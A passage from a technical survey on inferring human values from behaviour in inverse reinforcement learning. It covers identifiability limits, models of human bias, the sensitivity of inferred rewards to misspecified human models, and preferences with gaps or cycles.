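Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a sensible pair must specify how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone offers for wine and, separately, for chocolate. Second, it must settle questions on which people differ. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently, and people have changed their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Third, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for centuries without agreeing on one. The third argument is weak because a simple rule might exist that nobody has found.

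A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the learner needs only people's values, which could be fairly simple if most of the complexity lies in their biases. That may be true, but a reward of zero everywhere is simpler still. The paper's main conclusion also holds if the conjecture is false, because the sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the learner still could not pick it out by its simplicity.

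### Unlimited data and perfect prediction

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without using any measure of complexity. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty, and he considers it wide open.

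Engineers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only allows a system to imitate her. It does not identify which parts of her behaviour the system should discard to do better than she does. For example, in Shah and colleagues' maze experiments, the network that best predicted a perfect planner's moves learned almost nothing about the rewards.

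Christiano expects that describing how people depart from pursuing fixed goals would be about as hard as describing all their behaviour. He also thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano doubts that a simple model of error would work for designing a city or running a company.

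### Other people, brains, speech and evolution

People infer each other's values all the time, and the human judges in Evans and colleagues' study often explained the same walk in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people reach similar conclusions from behaviour that fits any values, they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. A designer could try to copy these assumptions, but people's agreement does not show that the assumptions are correct. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that people read each other well mainly within groups of similar people.

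A learner might also look inside the brain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that hand. Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. Her call therefore fits two exactly opposite reward functions. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

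Examining a person's internal program can separate values from mistakes only if we know what the parts of the program represent, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way. Armstrong describes a machine whose complete program we know. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a second button instead. We can't determine from the program alone whether the switch forces the machine to act against its values, frees it to follow them, or changes what it values.

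The policy in the theorem covers everything Alice does, including what she says. If we ask her what she wants, her answers are therefore part of the behaviour that fits any values. They become evidence of her values once we assume that sincere statements are usually accurate. This assumption is plausible, but it describes how values relate to behaviour, so it belongs in the human model.

*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) proves that survey answers can help to recover how people would choose in different circumstances, even if their answers to hypothetical questions differ from their real choices. The proof assumes that the answers capture the hidden factors behind those real choices. The result would help to predict whether a smoker buys cigarettes at a higher price, but it would not show whether buying them is a mistake.

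Evolutionary fitness is another possible standard. A commenter argued that if pressing the switch made a living creature less likely to survive and reproduce, we should conclude that the switch damaged it. Christiano agrees that "reproductive success" may be the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising, but says it is not the answer we are looking for. Someone who uses contraception, for example, is not necessarily making a mistake. Evolutionary history can help explain where a bias came from, but a learner still needs a reason to treat it as a bias.

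### Modest assumptions

Critics point out that nobody takes the degenerate pairs seriously. One commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If the learner assumes that such choices are mostly sensible, it can reject any explanation on which he always does what he likes least. The commenter proposed collecting many examples of what people do and avoid, and scoring each pair by how well it explains them. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions exclude many reward functions, including the absurd ones in his post, but he doubted that the remaining ones would all be safe. He asked to see the assumptions written out in full.

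Suppose a system learning a person's values assumes that people do better than chance over their lives as a whole. This excludes someone who always chooses the worse option, but not someone who chooses well in everything except smoking. The system still can't tell whether a woman who smokes enjoys it or wants to stop, since she may manage the rest of her life well either way. It therefore doesn't know whether she would want it to buy her cigarettes or help her quit.

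A modest assumption can also be false. Another participant asked what would happen if human activity were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. A learner that assumed people are good at getting what they want would infer that they want that future. A third participant suggested requiring that the values be simple and that the model treat humans as effective at achieving them, but noted that this tends to mistake simple by-products of human activity, such as increasing entropy, for values. Adding ordinary assumptions weakens the claim that behaviour tells us nothing about values, but the errors that remain are harder to notice than the absurd ones.

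### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A learner cannot deduce these from observations alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They hope that a small set of these assumptions would allow a learner to infer the rest from enough data. Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal is one candidate.

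Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of several kinds of assumptions. Some are about interpreting behaviour, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Some rank a person's preferences, for instance by putting moral values above tastes. Others describe how she would like to change, perhaps by losing her unconscious prejudices, or extend her preferences to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too long to write by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. Programmers may also add assumptions unknowingly when they correct "obvious" errors in data.

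Their model of a video recommender shows what depends on these labels. Each simulated user has five preferences, such as for certain genres, and five weaknesses, such as for cliffhangers. The probability that she watches a video to the end is

exp(−x² − y²)

where x is the distance between the video and her preferences, and y is the distance between the video and her weaknesses. The formula treats both distances identically, so viewing records alone cannot show which five features she values and which five exploit her.

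Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users and set the value of whatever else each user could be doing at 0. On average, a system that knew all ten features and picked the video the user was most likely to finish succeeded about 77% of the time, but its choices were worth about −2.4 to the user. A system that picked the video closest to the user's preferences succeeded about 46% of the time, and its choices were worth about 3. These numbers follow from how they built the model, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure it in real recommenders. They also warn that a system that learns people's weaknesses in order to correct for them could use the same knowledge to exploit people.

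*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that IRL and assistance games, which include cooperative IRL, already make a normative assumption by treating a description of human behaviour as a specification of what an AI system should pursue. The paper adds that a system can be uncertain about which utility function a person has while still assuming that she has one.

### Formal results since 2025

Several recent papers prove that choices can reveal hidden features of a decision-maker, but their proofs assume part of the human model. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person whose choices mix two systems of thought, one of them deliberate. It proves that her choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover her deliberate ranking, partly because adding a third option changes her relative chances of choosing the first two. If the model is right, an analyst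 could learn whether a smoker ranks quitting first when she deliberates. Treating that ranking as her real values would require a further normative assumption.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) examines when an analyst who sees only how many people choose each option can work out how common each type of person is. It proves that, except in rare special cases, this is possible exactly when the analyst can match every type to a different option that it might choose. Suppose contented smokers never sign up for a course on quitting, and smokers who want to quit sign up half the time. If 20% of all smokers sign up, 40% want to quit. The analyst must know beforehand which types never choose which options, which here includes assuming that no contented smoker would sign up.

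*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what is best for her. If an observer makes only the weak assumption that her average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer generally cannot infer her full preferences from her behaviour, because it may show too little about how she ranks the worse options. Assuming noisy choice gives better guarantees, but the paper concedes that this is not a realistic model of bounded rationality, since it requires her to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

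Even a perfect maximiser can be hard to predict from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who knows an AI system's goal and watches it in an environment where it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and a new drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. From the system's earlier behaviour, the observer can tell only that it would judge the second treatment to be between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, where the largest possible difference is 1, so the observer cannot predict which treatment it would choose. With people, the observer is also unsure what the goal is and how well they pursue it.

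A model of human choice can be wrong without causing any visible failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not choose as the method assumes, it still infers a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be theirs.

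## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred values

Every model of a human is wrong to some degree, so designers need to know how much the errors matter. Suppose a woman can walk to a reward worth 1 to her, two steps away, or one worth 10, six steps away. The task ends when she reaches either, and delay doesn't reduce the value of either reward. But she plans only four steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the far reward and takes the near one. A learner that assumes she plans perfectly infers that the far reward is worth at most 1 to her. If it then acted on her behalf, it would choose the near reward, and she would get 1 instead of 10.

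Assuming noisy choice does not solve the problem. Suppose the learner uses β = 0.5 and starts with equal probabilities that the far reward is worth 0 or 10 to her. Under its model, she takes the near reward 62% of the time if the far one is worth 0, and 1.1% of the time if it is worth 10. After she takes the near reward once, the learner gives the true value of 10 a probability of only 1.7%. A learner with the correct model of how far ahead she plans would stay at 50%, since she would have made the same choice in either case. The first learner would also have stayed at 50%, and so been more accurate, if it had ignored her choice.

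### Biases as changes to one equation

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan study many such errors within one framework. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfect planner values a state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

For each action a, the planner considers every state s′ that might come next. She adds the immediate reward r to the value of that state, discounted by γ, and weights the result by the probability P of ending up there. The value of the present state is the sum of these weighted results for the best action. She can solve the equation by setting all values to 0 and applying it repeatedly, and each application lets her see one step further ahead. The woman in the example stops after four applications, so a reward six steps away doesn't affect her choice.

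Each bias is a change to one part of this procedure.

| Part changed | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Average over actions, giving better ones exponentially more weight | Noisy choice |
| Probabilities | Raise each to the power n, then rescale them to sum to 1 | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
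| Rewards | Use logarithms of gains and losses, with losses multiplied by c | Insensitivity to scale, and loss aversion if c is large |
| Sum of present and future | Replace the sum with a maximum | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Lower γ, or use a hyperbolic form | Short-sightedness |
| Number of applications | Stop after h | Short planning horizon |

For example, suppose a step on ice goes the intended way 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. Someone with an illusion of control of n = 2 believes that it goes the intended way 97% of the time, because 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

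Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias rather than recruiting real ones, because real people have a mixture of biases that an experimenter cannot assign, and nobody can look up their true reward functions to check what a learner infers. The simulations therefore show what would follow if people had these biases, but not how closely real people fit the equations.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

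The main simulations used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. A learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function, so lower was better. A learner that assigned equal probability to all 64 would score ln 64, or 4.16.

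When the learner knew the person's exact bias, biased behaviour was often more informative than perfect planning. With enough data, every bias in the table except the change to rewards had at least one setting that was more informative than rational behaviour, and optimism with ω = 3.16 did best. However, this compares only the most favourable setting of each bias. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

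A perfect planner may do the same thing whatever her values are. In one grid, a large reward was worth 4 and a smaller, closer one was worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner went to the large reward in both cases, so an observer could not learn what the small one was worth. A planner who looked five steps ahead went to the small reward only if it was worth 1, so an observer could infer its value from her route.

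The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her values were, but one with a shorter planning horizon left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The last column below is the geometric mean, calculated from the reported scores.

| Driver's horizon | Learner's score | Probability given to the true reward function |
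|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Chan and colleagues also prove that a learner can identify a reward function completely from noisy choices in cases where perfect choices reveal nothing about it. If A is always better than B, a perfect maximiser always picks A, however much she prefers it. The more a noisy chooser prefers A, the more often she picks it, so a learner that knows β can work out the strength of her preference from her choices.

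### Mistaking a bias for noise

The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that assumed everyone was a noisy chooser with β = 10. For systematically biased people, the learner could have done better by keeping its initial beliefs, as in the opening example. The mismatch between person and model mattered far more than which bias the person had. Horter and colleagues also found that training a language model on biased labels with a fixed β made it less accurate.

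A roughly correct model of the person was often enough to avoid this distortion. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed noisy choice. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than assuming noisy choice. When the person had a short planning horizon, a learner that thought she discounted the future steeply still inferred her rewards better than one that treated her choices as noisy.

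This is encouraging for designers who can identify a person's main bias. But Chan and colleagues say a system still needs a precise model of human behavior to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. They also suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but nobody had tested this with real users.

### A bound on the error

Large errors in a model of the human can clearly distort the inferred values, but a designer who keeps improving the model also wants to know whether the small errors that remain are safe. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about small errors. Both concern a learner that picks the reward parameters that make the observed behaviour most probable.

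They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

model error = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / m(a))

Here π(a) is how often the person takes action a, and m(a) is how often the model predicts that she will, given her true rewards. The error in the inferred values is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

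The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any set of observed actions and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model's predictions, but whose true reward parameters are very far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters.

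In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which end she prefers. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people who prefer the low end hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. For them, each setting in that interval is more probable than any setting outside it, so the observed choice is evidence that θ is close to 0. If the interval is narrow enough, they still hardly ever choose a setting inside it, so the learner's model describes them almost perfectly overall.

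This person is contrived, since her quirk sits exactly where the learner happened to look. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. Their encouraging theorem excludes them by assuming that the behaviour, both real and modelled, is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. It then gives

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × model error

where the model error is averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly her behaviour responds to her rewards.

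Log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, is a curve that always bends downwards. As the parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make her switch to vanilla. Strong log-concavity also requires the curve to bend downwards by at least c everywhere.

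Suppose A is worth 0.85 more than B to someone. The learner assumes β = 1 and expects her to pick A 70% of the time, but she is more careful and picks it 80% of the time. The model error is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. To explain the 80%, the learner infers a difference of 1.39, so the squared error is about 0.29. If we consider only differences between −1.39 and 1.39, c is 0.16, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.32.

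The guarantee weakens quickly as c falls. With c = 0.001, the same model error would allow a squared error of about 50. Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up from the centre is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not between 4 and 6.

They also calculate how large the model error can become when a person has a particular bias. If she discounts the future by γ₁ and the learner assumes γ₂, then

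model error ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂))

where R_max is the largest reward. The limit is proportional to the difference between the discount factors, but the denominator makes it very loose for people who plan far ahead. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a model error of 400. A model that expected 70% where the truth was 80% had an error of 0.026.

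### Testing the bound

Hong and colleagues' experiments gave better results than these limits would suggest. In three simulated grids, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross a more dangerous area to reach a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal, while others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The learner assumed that people chose noisily but had neither bias. As the biases grew, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose less than proportionally to the error in the learner's model of the person.

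The researchers then used a version of Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy and colleagues had studied players' mistaken beliefs about physics. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated players who either misjudged the thrusters' strength or had not finished learning the game. Again, small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred position.

In a test with human data, ten people played the game, and they often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the combined play of all ten and used it as the true human policy. The learner's model of the human mixed this program with a near-optimal player. As the program's share of the mixture rose, both the model error and the error in the inferred landing position fell.

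This shows that the theorem's prediction can hold for biases that no researcher designed. But the test made improvement easy, because each new model was closer to the exact policy that generated the data. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model might describe some choices better and others worse. The learner also had to infer just one number from a limited range. In the grids it considered values of the goal from 1 to 4, so it could never be wrong by more than 2.

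### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Two reward functions with similar parameters can still lead to different behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use two stricter tests. The weaker test requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger test requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data, so any error in the inferred reward function comes from the model of the human.

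A learner that assumes perfect optimality fails even the weaker test if the person follows any other rule. For some reward function, that rule produces actions that are not exactly the best ones. The learner treats them as exactly the best ones, so it infers a reward function with the wrong optimal policies.

The noisy-choice model tolerates more error. It passes the weaker test as long as the person sometimes takes every action and, in every situation, takes the best action most often. Her other choices need not follow the exponential formula. But it passes the stronger test only if she really is a noisy chooser with one β for all her choices and the model is wrong only about β.

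Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone. She picks the best one 50% of the time, the worthless one 30% of the time, and the one worth 9 only 20% of the time, because she often overlooks it. A learner that assumes she picks better options more often will correctly rank the best option first, but it will rank the worthless option above the one worth 9. This error does no harm while the best option is available, but if that option becomes unavailable, a system acting for her would choose the worthless one.

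Many of the errors psychologists have documented violate even the weaker condition. The noisy-choice model is not guaranteed to recover the optimal policy for the woman with the four-step horizon, because she usually takes the worse option.

Skalse and Abate also found that no standard model guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how the environment responds to the person's actions. This was worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to roughly correct policies, but left the question for later work.

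### When a slight error is costly

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how different two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure, called a STARC distance, first removes differences that do not affect how a reward function ranks policies, then rescales both functions to the same size. A distance of 0 means the functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that rates all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from any function that does not. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function loses little reward under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

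On this measure, they can state exactly which errors the noisy-choice model tolerates. The inferred values are guaranteed to be within a given distance of the person's true values if and only if she acts as the model predicts for someone whose values are within that distance of hers. This condition is hard to check, so they also examine three common errors.

#### A slight difference in behaviour

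The noisy-choice model with β = 1 predicts that a person picks A over B 50.25% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more. These predictions are almost identical, although the preferences are opposite. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the human model predicts, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards.

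A reward difference of 0.01 with β = 1 leads to the same choices as a difference of 10 with β = 0.001, so the learner cannot be sure whether the person hardly cares which option she gets. Excluding reward functions that contain only small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because large numbers can cancel out over a journey and leave only a tiny part that affects her choices.

#### A slightly wrong discount factor

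Suppose a person discounts by 0.94 per step, but the learner assumes 0.95. She can go straight to her destination or take a detour with two legs. The learner finds a reward function that fits her behaviour. Adding 950 to the reward for the detour's first leg and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second gives another function that fits equally well, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. The learner cannot tell the two functions apart from her behaviour. But the change makes the detour worth 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10 more under her actual discount factor, which may be enough to reverse which route is better.

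If the learner's discount factor were closer to the human's, larger numbers would have the same effect. This is why Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference, however small the error in the discount factor. The theorem applies to perfect-optimality, noisy-choice and maximum-entropy models.

#### A slightly wrong model of the environment

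The same limit applies if the learner misjudges how the environment works. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone who tries to move right on slippery ground goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, while another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give 1 on average, so behaviour on slippery ground does not distinguish them if the rewards for moving left mirror these. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, moving right has a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

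### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues give a formula that bounds how far a wrong discount factor can distort the inferred values, while Skalse and Abate prove that no such bound exists. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions and use different measures of error.

| Work | Assumptions | Measure of error in the values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Simulated people with known biases | Probability given to the true reward function | Treating bias as noise can be worse than no inference |
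| Hong and colleagues, discouraging theorem | Continuous actions and a person designed to mislead | Squared distance | A tiny model error can cause a very large error |
| Hong and colleagues, encouraging theorem | One best-fitting reward function and strong log-concavity | Expected squared distance | The error is at most 2/c times the model error |
| Skalse and Abate, 2023 | Unlimited data and almost any reward function | Same optimal policies, or same ranking of all policies | Noisy choice tolerates many errors on the weaker test and only a wrong β on the stronger |
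| Skalse and Abate, 2024 | Unlimited data and almost any reward function | Largest possible STARC distance | Slight errors can be very costly |

The detour example violates the assumptions behind the encouraging theorem. Adding 950 to the reward for one leg and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so no single reward function fits best. Because behaviour does not respond to that change in the rewards, c would have to be 0, which would make the bound of 2/c infinite. Hong and colleagues' learner had to infer only the position of a landing pad, so it could not offset a change in one reward with a change in another.

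In the example with A and B, the difference comes from how error is measured. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, so mistaking 0.01 for −0.01 is a very small error. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, it is the largest error possible because it reverses the preference. Their measure is more relevant when a system will optimise the inferred values, since an optimiser will choose the wrong option even if the inferred preference for it is slight.

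Skalse and Abate criticise the encouraging theorem for relying on a condition that nobody has shown to hold in typical cases. Hong and colleagues also warn that a designer who trusted the bound when its conditions failed could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

One bad pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee in Skalse and Abate's framework, even if the learner would be nearly right about most people. Few people are likely to value one leg of a journey at 950 and the next at −1,000. Ramachandran and Amir's proposed priors, which favour rewards near zero, would make such values improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer then has to be sure that the candidates still include the person's true reward function.

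These methods are therefore safest for narrow tasks where the designer already knows most of the reward function and needs to infer only a few numbers. With a flexible reward function, a close match to a person's behaviour is weak evidence that the learner has inferred their values correctly. Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned reward functions, combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and using optimisation methods that allow for mistakes in the reward.

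### Extensions since 2024

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring their results into one framework that also covers how ambiguous behaviour leaves a person's values when the human model is correct. They do not expect anyone to eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because that would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

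Their earlier paper left open whether their theorem about discount factors has an equivalent for hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies the related question of how far behaviour identifies the rewards of someone who discounts hyperbolically.

Another approach is to estimate a person's biases instead of assuming them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on research into construals, the simplified pictures of a problem that people plan with, and infers limits on attention from behaviour. The paper's practical reason for modelling people's actual limits is that AI systems that learn to cooperate by practising with other AI systems perform poorly with human partners, whose behaviour they have not been trained to expect.

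Even an accurate model can become outdated as a person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring beliefs and biases, including those of Evans and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues, assume that the person's policy is fixed. Hong and colleagues simulated players who had not finished learning, but kept each player's skill constant. If someone improves during the observations, a value learner that uses a model fitted to her first attempts will misinterpret her later ones. For example, a player who lands short of the pad at first and reaches it a week later may have become better at steering, but a value learner that assumes constant skill could conclude that she now wants to land somewhere else.

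## Inference when preferences have gaps or cycles

Even with a perfect model of a person, a learner cannot recover a single value function if the person doesn't have one. People sometimes leave options unranked and sometimes choose in cycles, and the learner has to handle the two differently. It can represent unranked options with several value functions instead of one. No set of value functions can represent a cycle, so for cycles the learner has to work with the comparisons themselves.

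### Several value functions at once

Economists doubted the completeness axiom from the start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose, and he developed a theory of expected utility without it (1962, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*).

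In the form that later economists gave to this idea, a set U of value functions represents a person's preferences:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

When the value functions that describe a person rank two options differently, the person has no ranking between those options. Suppose someone cares about both income and craft but has no settled way of trading one off against the other. Two value functions, with invented numbers, describe her view of four jobs.

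| Job | Function that stresses income | Function that stresses craft |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 3 |
| Law with a small raise | 11 | 4 |
| Teaching | 8 | 7 |
| Music | 4 | 9 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, but only one ranks the two law options above music. The small-improvement test is designed to detect this pattern, which no single function could describe.

The set also ranks gambles. A coin toss between law and music is worth 7 on average under the first function and 6 under the second, while teaching is worth 8 and 7. She therefore prefers teaching to the coin toss, although she can't rank teaching against law or music. A system that mistook the gap in her preferences for indifference might toss the coin for her, which is worse than teaching under both functions.

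In a 1964 correction under the same title, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a suitable set of utility functions exists if preferences meet the other standard axioms and the outcomes satisfy a technical condition, which any finite list of outcomes satisfies. McCarthy and colleagues found that continuity and independence are not always enough to guarantee such a set in very large spaces of options, but this hardly matters to a learner with a finite list.

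Dubra and colleagues also showed that the set is unique in a certain sense, but behaviour still doesn't identify each function in it. If we add the average of the two functions in the table to the set, her preferences stay the same, because the average ranks any two options the same way whenever both functions agree on them. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives two interpretations of such a set, both consistent with the same rankings: the person may be unsure about her future tastes, or she may in effect consist of several agents with a function each.

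A Bayesian learner keeps many candidate reward functions on the assumption that one of them is correct and that more data will show which. But if the person's preferences have a gap, several functions remain however much data the learner collects.

### How noisy choice hides a gap

Suppose a person picks a law job over a music job half the time, and still picks it half the time when it comes with a raise. Between the two law jobs, she picks the one with the raise 95% of the time. A noisy-choice learner with β = 1 that saw only her choices between music and law without the raise would infer a value difference of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, meaning that she is indifferent.

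The model can't fit all three comparisons at once. The choices involving music imply that the raise is worth nothing, while the 95% implies that it is worth 2.94. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit puts music 0.66 above law and 0.66 below law with the raise. The learner would predict that she picks music over law 66% of the time, and law with the raise over music equally often. In this fit, a small raise turns law from the worse option into the better one, although the raise didn't change how often she chose law over music.

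A learner that allows for gaps could measure how large a raise it takes to end the even split. If she still splits evenly with a $20,000 raise but reliably chooses law with a $30,000 raise, she probably has a gap. Carelessness is less likely, since it would also have made her choices between the two law jobs erratic. Most preference data for language models don't include a series of slightly improved answers, so a developer who sees an even split usually can't tell what caused it.

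### Acting on agreement, asking or waiting

A system with a set of value functions can act where they all agree. Where they disagree, it can ask the person or keep to a default. Asking helps if she hasn't yet thought about the choice. If she has and still has no ranking, she needs to be able to say so.

A default protects her from a series of exchanges that would leave her worse off. Suppose she has the law job with the raise, and a system treats unranked jobs as interchangeable. It could move her to music, and then from music to law without the raise. Neither move takes her to a job she ranks lower than the one before, but the final job scores lower than the first on both functions. A system that moves her only when the new job scores higher on every function can't do this. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on her starting point, since such a system would leave her in whichever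 of law or music she started in.

The economists Naik and Reck consider a less strict planner. They note that policies which make nobody worse off are rare in practice, so a planner who waited for one would seldom act. Their cautious planner rates a policy lower the more its value varies across a person's conflicting preferences. With equal weights, law and music both average 6.5 in the example and teaching averages 7.5. Teaching's value also varies least across the functions, so the planner would choose it. But this calculation requires weights for the functions and a common scale, and neither can be inferred from her choices.

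### A rule from welfare economics

Welfare economists face the same problem when they evaluate policies for people whose choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better than y for someone only if she never chooses y when x is available. This must hold under every condition that may affect her choice but not how good the options are, such as the order of a list or when she decides.

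The students whose price for a keyboard depended on their social security number illustrate the rule. Suppose the most one student would pay ranges from $16 to $56, depending on the number she has just written down. Under the rule, having the keyboard is better for her than having $10, and having $60 is better than having the keyboard. The rule doesn't rank the keyboard against amounts between $16 and $56. If she has a separate value function for each condition, and could face any set of options under any condition, the rule ranks one option above another exactly when all those functions do.

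Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle. Suppose the rule ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available, but she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule settles more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

The proof depends on what people choose from larger sets. Someone offered two options at a time may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If those are the only data, the rule produces a cycle. If she would pick A from all three, C no longer counts as better than A, and the cycle disappears. RLHF mostly collects comparisons between pairs, so it lacks the data on larger sets that would help here.

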